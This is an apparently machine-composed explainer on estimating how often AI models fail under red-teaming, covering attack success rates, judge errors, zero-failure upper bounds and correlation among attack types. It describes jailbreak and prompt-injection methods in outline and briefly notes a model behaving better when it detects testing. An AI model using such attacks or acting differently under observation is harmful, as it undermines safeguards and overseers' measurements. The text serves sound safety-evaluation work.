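# Using varied and repeated attacks to estimate how often an AI model fails

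## What is being estimated when a model is attacked?

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI model to find its failures. A failure is a response or action that is harmful or forbidden under a stated rule, such as giving usable advice on making a weapon or sending a private file to a stranger. Most attacks on language models consist of text. In a jailbreak, a user disguises or reframes a forbidden request so that a model trained to refuse it will comply. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from work at Microsoft, in which an assistant summarises a user's email. A scammer sends the user a message containing hidden instructions, the assistant mistakes them for its real instructions, and the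 user gets a malicious link along with the summary.

At first, red-teamers mostly looked for examples of harmful responses. One example is enough to prove that a model can produce such a response, and the developer can then try to fix the weakness. Increasingly, red-teamers also publish an attack success rate (ASR), a percentage that readers use to decide whether one model is safer than another. It is not obvious what the numerator and denominator of this percentage should be.

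### Goals, attempts and judges

A tester might want to know whether a chatbot will write a fraudulent email in the name of a bank. That email is the goal, meaning the particular failure the tester tries to cause. The tester might present the request as fiction, or translate it into a language that the model's safety training barely covered. Each of these is an attack type, meaning a family of attacks that work on the model in the same way, whatever their wording. In one attempt, the tester sends an attack once and a judge decides once whether the response counts as a failure. The judge may be a person, a program or another model. The model picks each next word partly at random, so the same message can get a refusal the first time and the email the second. Each attempt therefore samples one of the many responses the model could have given.

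Suppose the tester now uses the fiction attack to pursue four goals, making five attempts at each. The judge finds two failures among the 20 responses, both of them bank emails. The success rate is 10% of attempts but 25% of goals, since the attack reached one goal of the four. If the two failures had been on different goals, the rate over attempts would still be 10%, but the rate over goals would have risen to 50%. Both figures are called attack success rate. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, define it as the share of attempts that succeed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that published figures, despite the name, reflect the share of goals reached.

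Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate is the joint result of the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model (who attacks, with what knowledge, and with how many attempts) and the sampling method, not a property of the model. Changing any of the last four changes the rate even when the model stays the same. For example, Microsoft's red team tested a model that accepts both text and images. The model usually refused illegal requests that the testers typed, but often complied when they placed the same sort of instruction on an image. A tester who only typed requests would have reported a low failure rate.

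### Four failure rates

Take m attack types, and let pⱼ stand for the probability that a single attempt of type j causes a failure, averaged over the goals. The average rate per attempt is then

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ

where the weights w add up to 1 and give each type's share of the mix. A developer who runs the same suite of attacks on every new version of a model wants this quantity, because it shows whether the new version resists that suite better than the old one did. It has no meaning until somebody states the mix, and choosing the weights is a problem of its own.

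ASR@k is the share of goals on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If there are n goals, a single attempt reaches goal i with probability qᵢ, and the attempts are independent, then

ASR@k = [(1 − (1 − q₁)ᵏ) + … + (1 − (1 − qₙ)ᵏ)] / n

A security team asks for this figure when an attacker can try repeatedly. Here, k might be the number of messages an account can send before the service suspends it. The figure rises with k, sometimes steeply. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that prompt injection succeeds about 50% of the time when attackers get ten attempts. If every goal were equally vulnerable, a success rate of only 6.7% per attempt would produce that result (own calculation).

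The rate under the most successful attack type is max(p₁, …, pₘ). It matters more than the average to anyone who expects attackers to find out what works and tell each other, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that hand-written jailbreaks circulate widely on online forums. A tester who tries many types on one set of goals and reports the best score from that same set will tend to overstate the rate, because the best score is partly due to luck. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore distinguish the best attack's rate on the goals used to select it from its rate on new goals. The maximum covers only the attack types the tester listed.

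The rate in deployment is a weighted average again, but over everything the model receives in use:

d₁r₁ + d₂r₂ + d₃r₃ + …

Here d is the share of traffic made up of a given kind of input, and r is the probability that such an input causes a failure. An operator or regulator needs this quantity to predict how many harmful responses a million conversations will produce. Red-teaming seldom measures it directly, because red-teamers choose hostile inputs and most users are not hostile. Kaur lists a match between test inputs and deployment inputs among the minimum requirements for inferring anything about deployment from a test. Even hostile traffic may differ from a test suite, because research concentrates on sophisticated attacks while real attackers mostly use simple ones, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues.

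The four quantities can differ widely for the same model. Suppose a model faces ten attack types, nine of which never work, while the tenth works on 2% of attempts whatever the goal. The average over an equal mix is 0.2%, and the rate under the most successful type is 2%. An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts on each goal with that type reaches 64% of goals. If one message in 10,000 is an attack of that type, and nothing else causes a failure, the deployment rate is two in a million (own calculations). All four numbers are correct, and any of them could be reported as the model's failure rate.

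### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues apply the statistical distinction between an estimate and an estimand to attack success rates. A reported success rate is an estimate, computed from the attacks that somebody happened to run. The estimand is the unknown probability that the estimate is supposed to approximate. Comparing two success rates makes sense if the two estimands are worth comparing, a condition they call conceptual coherence, and if each estimate is a sound measurement of its own estimand. Their analogy is a drug trial that compares survival after two years on the new drug with survival after three years on the old one. Enrolling more patients would not make that comparison valid.

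Huang and colleagues (2023) compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. GCG, an existing method that searches step by step for a string of characters to append to the request, scored 31%. Their own method, Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings under which the model samples its words, scored 89%. They concluded that Generation Exploitation was the more effective attack.

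The two scores came from different procedures. For GCG, the researchers ran 500 search steps per request and drew one response using the final string. For their own method, they drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, for a total of 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge evaluated only that one. The 89% for their method therefore approximates the chance that at least one of 392 responses is a failure, while the 31% for GCG is the chance that a single response is. A request that succeeds on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

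To see how much of the effect came from the extra tries, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of the model with the same 100 requests, drawing 49 responses under each of the 49 settings. The success rate of a single response stayed near 20% under nearly all settings, but the rate of at least one success in 49 rose as sampling became more random. More randomness made success less likely for many requests, but it raised the probability for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, which made at least one success in 49 tries much more likely.

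Chouldechova and colleagues then tested requests without any attack technique. They took 160 requests from another group's comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, at a very high randomness setting. They got at least one success on 83% of the requests, while the best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model. Different judges scored the two results, so their closeness is only suggestive. Chouldechova and colleagues also point out that many of the 160 requests are innocuous questions that a model may properly answer, which makes success on them easy.

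Llama 2 dates from 2023, and none of these percentages carries over to current models, but the mismatch between 392 tries and one does not depend on the model. The 89% is a reasonable estimate of ASR@392, and a defender whose attackers can easily retry should want to know it. The mistake is comparing it with GCG's single-try figure of 31%. A fairer comparison that has been suggested would credit GCG with the best of 392 of its 500 strings. Generation Exploitation might still do better, but the 89% and 31% figures cannot show whether it would.

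### Errors by the judge

Two success rates can share an estimand and still mislead because the judge errs. Let α be the true failure rate, s the share of true failures that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless responses on which it raises a false alarm. The expected reported rate is

sα + f(1 − α)

When the true failure rate α is small, nearly all responses are harmless, so false alarms can outnumber real failures. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on automated penetration testing, considers a judge that looks for telltale phrases. The judge catches 90% of true failures but also flags 30% of harmless responses. If α were 5%, it would flag 33% of all responses as failures (own calculation), and only about one in seven of those would be real.

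In principle, testers can correct for the judge's errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect judge inflates low rates and deflates high ones, and they recover the true rate by subtracting f from the reported rate and dividing by s − f. For rare failures, this requires a very precise estimate of f. If testers check the judge on 200 harmless responses and it wrongly flags four, their best estimate of f is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 5% (own calculation). A true failure rate of 0.5% would be too small to distinguish from that uncertainty. Testers also can't safely reuse a correction from another model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge's error rates differed between models, and that using one correction for all of them could reverse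 which model scored better. That case involved answers to exam questions, but the algebra is the same for attacks.

Automated judges can disagree considerably about how often real attacks succeed. Wan and colleagues gave the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models to eight automated judges. Human labels put the success rate at 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other, while the judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge rated the newer model about twice as vulnerable as the older, and another rated it less than half as vulnerable, although the second difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The human labels came from a single annotator, so they are a reference point and may contain errors. The judges disagreed partly because some counted any compliance as success, while others required output that could plausibly do harm.

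Repeated tries make a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flags just 0.5% of harmless responses, independently each time, a model that never fails has an 86% chance of appearing to fail at least once in 392 tries (own calculation). *Best-of-N* attacks have this problem because they send a request many times with small random changes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a human check of more than 6,000 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. In one of its comparisons, best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before correction for false alarms and the lowest after it.

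When a test reports no failures, the worry is that the classifier missed some. In Wan and colleagues' study, the annotator labelled 48 attacks as successful. One widely used classifier missed 21 of them and another missed 35. At the first classifier's miss rate, testers who rely on it would overlook more than 40% of the failures they provoke.

### Two tests without a failure

Suppose two teams test the same model, using a judge that makes no errors. In Test A, the first team makes 1,000 attempts with one attack type. In Test B, the second team also makes 1,000 attempts, 50 with each of 20 attack types, including the one from Test A. Both teams pursue the same goals and choose all their attacks in advance. Neither test finds a failure.

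The person deciding whether to release the model now has two reports, each showing no failures in 1,000 attempts. The first team used a single attack route for all 1,000 attempts. The second team made 50 attempts on each of 20 routes, including the one the first team used. Which result should be more reassuring?

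## What does a long run of failed attacks of one kind show?

A thousand failed attempts are evidence against a high failure rate, but they do not prove that a model never fails. If each attempt independently causes a failure with probability p, the probability that n attempts cause no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 1,000, that is about 0.004% when the failure rate is 1%, 37% when it is 0.1%, and 90% when it is 0.01% (own calculations). A run of 1,000 failed attempts therefore all but rules out a 1% failure rate, but would be unsurprising if the rate were 0.01%.

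### The upper bound

To get an upper bound, statisticians look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 1,000 attempts, the upper bound p is 0.299%. The bound has 95% confidence because, if the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 such tests would end without a successful attack. This doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.299%, since calculating that probability would require a prior belief about the rate.

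In *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, Painsky (2022) derives a shortcut from the same equation. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and for 1,000 attempts it gives 0.30%.

The rule comes from medicine and was in print by 1975, according to the drug-safety paper *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it for samples of more than 30 patients in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). Surgeons at the time were claiming series of operations with no deaths or even no complications.

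A clean record may prove little, as one of Hanley and Lippman-Hand's examples shows. Radiologists know that an old contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction. The upper bound on the new agent's risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the known risk of the old agent. The new agent may be safer, but 167 patients are far too few to show it.

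### Other ways to compute it

The usual formula for a margin of error is useless when every attack has failed. It multiplies 1.96 by √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the model's observed failure rate, so when p̂ is zero the margin is zero too. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out this problem in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* and show that the formula also does badly in less extreme cases. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known true rates, and checked how often each type of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The simulated rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the 92.5% figure is not specific to the very low rates that matter in safety testing.

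The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids the collapse by working directly from the binomial probabilities. With no failures, its one-sided version is the formula above. The two-sided version allows 2.5% for error at each end instead of 5% at one end, which raises the upper limit to 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or 0.37% for 1,000 attempts (own calculation). Two reports of the same clean run can therefore give different bounds and both be correct. Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper-Pearson too cautious in general and prefer either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well in small samples. But for a clean run of 1,000, the two-sided Wilson limit is 0.38%, which is no tighter (own calculation).

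A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, which describes the tester's beliefs about p before the test. A Beta(a, b) prior is convenient, and is roughly equivalent to having already seen a failures in a + b attempts. After n attempts without a failure, the distribution becomes Beta(a, b + n). A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. With this prior, 1,000 attempts without a failure give a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.299%, almost the same as the rule of three's bound of 0.3%.

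That agreement depends on the choice of prior. Beta(0.5, 0.5), another standard choice for people who want to assume little, lowers the limit to 0.19% (own calculation). Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that no prior is neutral when the data contain no events. For the contrast agent, they tried a prior centred on the old agent's risk, with a 95% chance that the new risk was no more than five times as high, and the upper limit fell from 1.8% to 0.11%. Most of that fall comes from the assumption that the new agent resembles the old one. A developer who assumes that a new model is about as safe as the previous version can get a similarly low bound from equally few attempts, but a reader who doubts the assumption should ignore the bound.

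Winkler and colleagues also show that using the upper bound is not always cautious. One of them had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three upper bound on the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while their own estimate of the rate, based on the test's record and expert advice, gave 5.3%. Similarly, if a judge has never raised a false alarm in checks on harmless responses, assuming the highest false-alarm rate consistent with those checks is not cautious, because it makes a flagged response look less likely to be a real failure.

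### One bound, two different rates

If all 1,000 attempts count as independent, Tests A and B have the same upper bound, about 0.30%. The formula uses only the number of attempts and the number of failures, and both tests have the same number of each.

The bounds apply to different failure rates, though. Test A's bound is on the success rate of its one attack type, while Test B's is on the average success rate of 20 types, each tried equally often. Test B's bound holds even if some types work better than others, because unequal rates with the same average make a run with no successes less likely.

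Test A is much more informative about the type that both teams used. It puts an upper bound of 0.30% on that type's success rate, while Test B's 50 failed attempts give a bound of 5.8%. The 5.8% bound also applies to each of Test B's other types, for which Test A provides no bound. An average success rate of 0.29% across 20 types could mean that 19 never work and one works on 5.8% of attempts (own calculations).

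When a team tries many types of attack, one type may well produce no failures by luck. A team that finds failures with some types and then reports bounds only for the rest therefore needs to correct those bounds. A standard correction, which Painsky describes, replaces ln 0.05 with ln(0.05/k), where k is the number of types on the original list. For 20 types with 50 attempts each, this roughly doubles the bound on a type that produced no failures, from 6% to 12% by the approximate formula (own calculation). Test B does not need the correction, since none of its 20 types produced a failure. If even one type had a success rate above 5.8%, the whole test would have had less than a 5% chance of finding no failures.

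### How far a clean run should shift belief

An upper bound does not show how much a clean run should change anybody's mind. For that, Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under one, the failure rate is p_u, which is unacceptably high. Under the other it is an acceptable p_s. Dividing the probability of a clean run under the first by its probability under the second gives a likelihood ratio:

Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ

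Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by the ratio Λ₀ gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 means the test result is strong evidence that the model is safe.

Kaur sets p_s at half of p_u, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. With 1,000 attempts and an unacceptable rate of 1%, Λ₀ is 0.0065, so a clean run cuts the odds by a factor of about 150. With an unacceptable rate of 0.1% the ratio is 0.61, and with 0.01% it is 0.95 (own calculations). The rarer the failure in question, the less a clean run of fixed length shows about it. Kaur calculates how many attempts different standards of evidence require:

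| What the clean run should achieve | Unacceptable rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Leave an unsafe model less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Tests A and B, with 1,000 attempts each, meet all four standards at 1% and none at 0.1%. The right standard depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs the hundredfold cut.

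The same two hypotheses also give a likelihood ratio for a test with exactly one failure. If r is p_s divided by p_u, the ratio is

Λ₁ = (1/r) × [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ⁻¹

The factor 1/r reflects the failure, which is more likely from the unsafe model, and the rest reflects the attempts that produced no failure. A clean run and a single failure are equally strong evidence, in opposite directions, when p_u is approximately ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)]. With r at one half, that is about 0.69/n, or 0.069% for 1,000 attempts (own calculation). When p_u is lower, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean run. As p_u approaches zero, a clean run provides almost no evidence, while a single failure still doubles the odds that the model is unsafe if r is one half.

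When p_u is above the crossing point, the clean run is the stronger evidence. In Kaur's example of 520 prompts and an unacceptable rate of 1%, a clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. But at that rate a single failure is also evidence of safety. An unsafe model would fail about five times in 520 attempts on average, and an acceptable one between two and three times, so a single failure fits the acceptable model better. A single failure points towards danger but is outweighed by a clean run only when p_u is between the crossing point and twice that rate. For 1,000 attempts, that range is about 0.07% to 0.14% (own calculation).

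These points concern how often the model fails. If the question is whether it can produce a certain output at all, a single reproduced failure counts for far more than any number of failed attacks.

### Attacks that would have failed anyway

The two rates in the likelihood ratio depend on the attack as well as on the model. Kaur therefore rewrites them as q₁, the probability that the attack procedure succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀, the probability that it succeeds against a safe one. A failed trial is informative to the extent that q₁ exceeds q₀. The amount of evidence from each failed trial, which Kaur calls discrimination, is

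κ = |log₂[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]|

in units of bits, where one bit halves the odds.

Suppose a skilled attacker breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. A failed attempt is then nine times as likely against the safe model as against the unsafe one, so one failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. If a fixed set of prompts succeeds on 0.1% of attempts against an unsafe model and 0.05% against a safe one, it takes roughly 4,400 failed attempts to provide as much evidence.

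Now suppose the attacker breaks the safe model 85% of the time and still breaks the unsafe model 90% of the time. A failed trial has probability 0.15 if the model is safe and 0.1 if it is unsafe, so it reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by only a third. Five failed trials provide 2.92 bits of evidence, less than one failed trial in the first case. If both success rates were 90%, failed trials would provide no evidence. These figures are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of real attackers.

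Weak attacks can be just as uninformative. If Test A used an old jailbreak that every current model blocks, safe or not, both q₁ and q₀ would be practically zero, and 1,000 failed attempts would provide practically no evidence. The 0.30% bound would still be correct, but only for the success rate of an attack that nobody expected to work. Medical reviewers face the same problem when a trial reports no side effects. The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to check how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied.

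### What counts as one trial

The attacker in this example may send many messages before giving up. In an adaptive campaign, each message depends on the model's answer to the last one. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred probes, because the probes are neither independent nor alike. A second trial starts again with a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over from the first.

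The upper bound depends heavily on whether probes or campaigns count as trials. Ten failed campaigns of 100 probes each contain 1,000 failed probes, and treating the probes as independent trials gives the familiar bound of 0.30%. Counting campaigns gives ten trials and an upper bound of 26% on the probability that the next campaign succeeds (own calculation). The extra probes still help, because a longer campaign is more likely to break an unsafe model, but they raise q₁ rather than n.

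This rule is somewhat cautious. If each new probe had at least a 1% chance of breaking an unsafe model, however many had already failed, then 100 failed probes would be at least as informative as 100 independent trials at 1%. Testers can rarely justify that assumption, because an attacker whose first 50 ideas have failed may be running out of good ones.

Even in a fixed test, it can be unclear whether a failure rate is per prompt or per response. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, a model from 2023, in which testers drew five responses to each of 328 prompts and counted four prompts as having produced a harmful response. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts. Users would need the share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful, since they receive individual responses, but that share can't be calculated because the testers counted failures by prompt.

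### Why testers need a model that fails

To interpret a failed campaign, testers must know how often such a campaign succeeds when the model is capable of the failure. Kaur therefore calls for a positive control, a reference model known to be capable of the failure, on which testers measure q₁. Developers routinely build such models, but according to Kaur almost none report how often their red-teamers succeed against these models. Without that number, an outsider cannot tell whether a campaign failed because the model is secure or because the attack was weak.

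A few control runs give only a rough estimate of q₁. If nine of ten campaigns break the reference model, the best estimate is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. With q₀ at 10%, a failed campaign against the model under test would divide the odds by nine if q₁ is 90%, but only by two if q₁ is 55% (own calculations). q₀ is harder to estimate because it requires a model that testers already know is acceptable. If they know only that q₀ is below some value, using that value understates the evidence, which is safer than overstating it.

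The reference model may also differ from the target. If the target recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than usual, the success rate on the reference model will overstate how often the attacks would succeed on the target, and a failed campaign will be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

### Attacks unlike the ones tested

The 0.30% bound covers future attacks only if they come from the same source as the tested ones. If Test A used requests framed as fiction, its bound applies to more requests of that sort, with goals and wording chosen in the same way. It does not apply to requests in another language. It also does not apply to ordinary use, because the failures could occur on inputs that users send often but the test almost never includes. Kaur shows that a test with no failures places no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment unless some assumption connects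 the test inputs to the deployment inputs.

There is some evidence that the two sets differ considerably. Kaur compared two widely used collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure based on shared wording, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the users' queries. But those queries came from ordinary chats, so the collections might still resemble what real attackers send. Nobody has published a large enough sample of real attacks to check.

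Kaur proves that, for any limit on the number of attempts, there is a failure rate below which no clean run can provide a given amount of evidence, "whatever its prompt diversity". With at most 100,000 attempts, and a requirement only to halve the odds, that rate is about 0.0014%. The proof assumes that attempts are independent and all have the same probability of success, and under that assumption variety cannot make a difference. The theorem therefore cannot show that varied and repetitive tests are equally good, and more varied prompts may still be a remedy.

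Suppose a model is either secure against all 20 of Test B's attack types or has one weak type, equally likely to be any of the 20, on which 2% of attempts succeed. The vulnerable model's average failure rate across the 20 types is then 0.1%, and 1,000 independent attempts at that rate would miss the weakness 37% of the time. Test B misses it 36% of the time. Test A misses it 95% of the time, because in 19 cases out of 20 its team has picked a type that never works (own calculations).

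Variety therefore makes Test B about as informative as 1,000 independent attempts, but hardly more so, much as the theorem implies. Variety can help somewhat more when the model is very weak against one type of attack. If that type worked every time, trying each of the 20 types once would be certain to find it, while 20 attempts with types picked at random would miss it 36% of the time. Even then, halving the average failure rate doubles the number of attempts needed.

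Test A falls far short of that standard, and more attempts of the same type would not fix this, since even another 9,000 would leave a 95% chance of missing the weakness. Adding 9,000 attempts to Test B, spread evenly over the 20 types, would reduce its chance of missing the weakness from 36% to less than 0.01% (own calculations).

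## How much does one more attack of the same kind add?

One more attempt adds less when earlier attempts of the same type already predict its outcome well. A type of attack that never works is an extreme case, because every attempt with it fails.

Attempts of one type tend to succeed or fail together because they exploit the same weakness. If a developer has trained a model to recognise forbidden requests presented as fiction, the model will probably refuse the thousandth story as well as the first. If the training didn't cover fiction, many different stories will work.

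Repeated tests of the same prompt show this pattern strongly. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sent about 225 risky prompts to four models, three times each, and 14.4% of the responses were failures. If every prompt had been equally likely to cause a failure, about 63% of the prompt–model pairs would have had none in three tries (own calculation). The actual share was 81.7%, because a few prompts repeatedly caused failures. Results should be less alike for attacks of the same type with different wording, since Broadwater repeated identical prompts with the models' sampling randomness set to its minimum.

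### Correlation and the design effect

The usual measure of this likeness is the intra-type correlation ρ, the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts of the same type. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, work out the mathematics for repeated answers to one question, and it carries over to repeated attacks of one type. If pⱼ is the success rate of type j and p̄ is the average over types, then

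ρ = Var(pⱼ) / [p̄(1 − p̄)]

ρ is 0 if every type has the same success rate, and 1 if each type either always works or never does. Suppose the average rate is 1% and ρ is 0.1. One success with a type raises the chance that the next attempt of that type succeeds from 1% to 10.9%. One failed attempt lowers it only to 0.9% (own calculations).

Two tests can have the same average and very different correlations. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example from ordinary benchmarks. A group of models averaged about 83% on both word problems about tables and questions about whether an argument is logically valid. ρ was higher for the table problems because repeated tries at the same problem gave more consistent results, while results varied more between problems.

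To see what correlation does to precision, count each success as 1 and each failed attempt as 0. Each outcome has variance p̄(1 − p̄), and each pair of outcomes from the same type has covariance ρp̄(1 − p̄). With m attempts there are m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance of the number of successes is

mp̄(1 − p̄) + m(m − 1)ρp̄(1 − p̄) = mp̄(1 − p̄)[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent attempts would leave only the first term. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which comes from survey research, where people from one household tend to give similar answers. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent attempts that would estimate the average equally precisely. For T types with m attempts each, it is

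n_eff = Tm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

As m grows, this approaches T/ρ but never exceeds it. More attempts measure the chosen types' rates more accurately, but they don't reduce the random error from the choice of types.

At ρ = 0.1, any number of attempts of one type is worth fewer than ten independent attempts. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a paper on human ratings of AI answers, rearranges the formula to give the number of attempts needed for an effective size of n₀, which is n₀(1 − ρ)/(1 − n₀ρ). At ρ = 0.1, an effective size of 5 takes 9 attempts, 9 takes 81, and 9.9 takes 891 (own calculations).

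Test A's 1,000 attempts therefore have an effective size of about 10, and Test B's about 170, out of a possible 200. Spreading 50 more attempts over Test B's 20 existing types would add about 1.2 to its effective size, while using all 50 on one new type would add about 8.5 (own calculations).

### Upper bounds for Tests A and B

The 0.30% bound from the rule of three still holds for the success rate of the one attack type in Test A, and for the average success rate across the 20 types in Test B. Correlation matters for estimating the average across a wider population of types from which the tested ones were sampled. In that case, a run with no successful attacks might mean that the model is secure, or that the team happened to pick types the model resists.

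Unequal rates among attack types make a clean run less likely when the list of types is fixed, but more likely when the types are drawn at random, because the types the model is weakest against may be left out. Bay and Yearick prove more generally that, for a given average rate, any ρ above 0 makes it less likely that at least one attempt succeeds.

To calculate the new bounds, one needs to know how success rates are spread over the population of types. The beta-binomial model assumes that each type's rate comes from a Beta(α, β) distribution, with

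α = p̄(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − p̄)(1 − ρ)/ρ

The probability that m attempts with a randomly chosen type all fail is then

P₀ = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + m − 1)/(α + β + m − 1)

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that all the earlier ones did. The factors climb towards 1, so each further failed attempt is less surprising than the last and provides less evidence. For T independently chosen types the probability of a clean run is P₀ᵀ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p̄ at which this equals 0.05. The results for four values of ρ are as follows (own calculations):

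| ρ | Effective size, Test A | Effective size, Test B | Upper bound, Test A | Upper bound, Test B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 0.01 | 91 | 671 | 1.25% | 0.37% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 169 | 6.9% | 0.86% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 64 | 20% | 1.9% |

A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice in most data, but it quadruples Test A's bound while raising Test B's by about a quarter. At a correlation of 0.1, Test A's bound is eight times Test B's.

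These bounds assume that the teams picked attack types at random, which red-teamers rarely do. If they picked the types they thought most likely to work, the untested types probably succeed less often on average than the test suggests. If they picked well-known types that the developer had already trained the model to resist, the untested types may succeed much more often.

### Why the effective size can't go into the rule of three

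Dividing 3 by the effective size is a poor substitute for the beta-binomial model. At ρ = 0.1 it gives 30% for Test A, more than four times the beta-binomial bound, and 1.8% for Test B, about twice the beta-binomial bound. Kaur warns against a similar shortcut, putting the effective size into a Clopper-Pearson interval, because that interval requires a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends reporting the exact interval for the actual number of attempts alongside one that models the correlation.

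The shortcut fails because the design effect describes the variance of an average, whereas the upper bound depends on the probability of seeing no successes. If the success rate is 3%, ten independent attempts will often all fail, but 1,000 attempts with one type that has that rate almost never will. If the average rate is 6.9%, ten independent attempts would all fail about half the time. Under the Beta distribution with ρ = 0.1, 1,000 attempts with one randomly chosen type would all fail only 5% of the time, because only about one type in 20 has a success rate low enough for that to happen (own calculations).

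That last figure depends on the shape of the Beta distribution, which ρ alone doesn't determine. If 5% of attack types never work and the other 95% work on 69% of attempts, ρ is again 0.1, but the average success rate is 66%. Test A would still have a 5% chance of a clean run, since its team might have picked a type that never works. So with the same ρ, Test A's upper bound could be 6.9% or at least 66%, and the 30% from the shortcut could be far too low.

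Test B is much less sensitive to the shape of the distribution. If some types never work and the rest share a single rate, chosen so that ρ is still 0.1, Test B's bound rises from 0.86% to 1.6% (own calculations). Testing twenty types gives some evidence about what share of types never work, whereas testing one gives almost none. This is a stronger reason to prefer Test B than the difference in effective size, because it doesn't depend on assuming a Beta distribution.

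### Types, templates, prompts and responses

"Fifty attempts with each of 20 types" can describe very different tests. A type such as fiction includes many templates, for example a scene in a novel or a film script. The tester puts a particular goal into a template to make a prompt, and the model may answer the same prompt many times. Responses are usually most alike when they answer the same prompt, less alike when their prompts share only a template, and less alike still when their prompts share only a type.

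If v stands for the share of the total variance that arises at each level, the effective size follows from

1/n_eff = v(type)/types + v(template)/templates + v(prompt)/prompts + v(response)/responses

where each denominator is the total number of that item in the test, with equal numbers at each level. Suppose types account for 10% of the variance, templates for another 10%, prompts for 30%, and randomness in the response for the remaining 50%. If Test B's team writes a new template for every attempt, the effective size is 169, as before. With five templates per type, five prompts per template and two responses per prompt, it falls to 141. If the team writes one prompt per type and sends it 50 times, it is only 39 (own calculations with invented shares). All three designs involve 1,000 attempts and 20 attack types.

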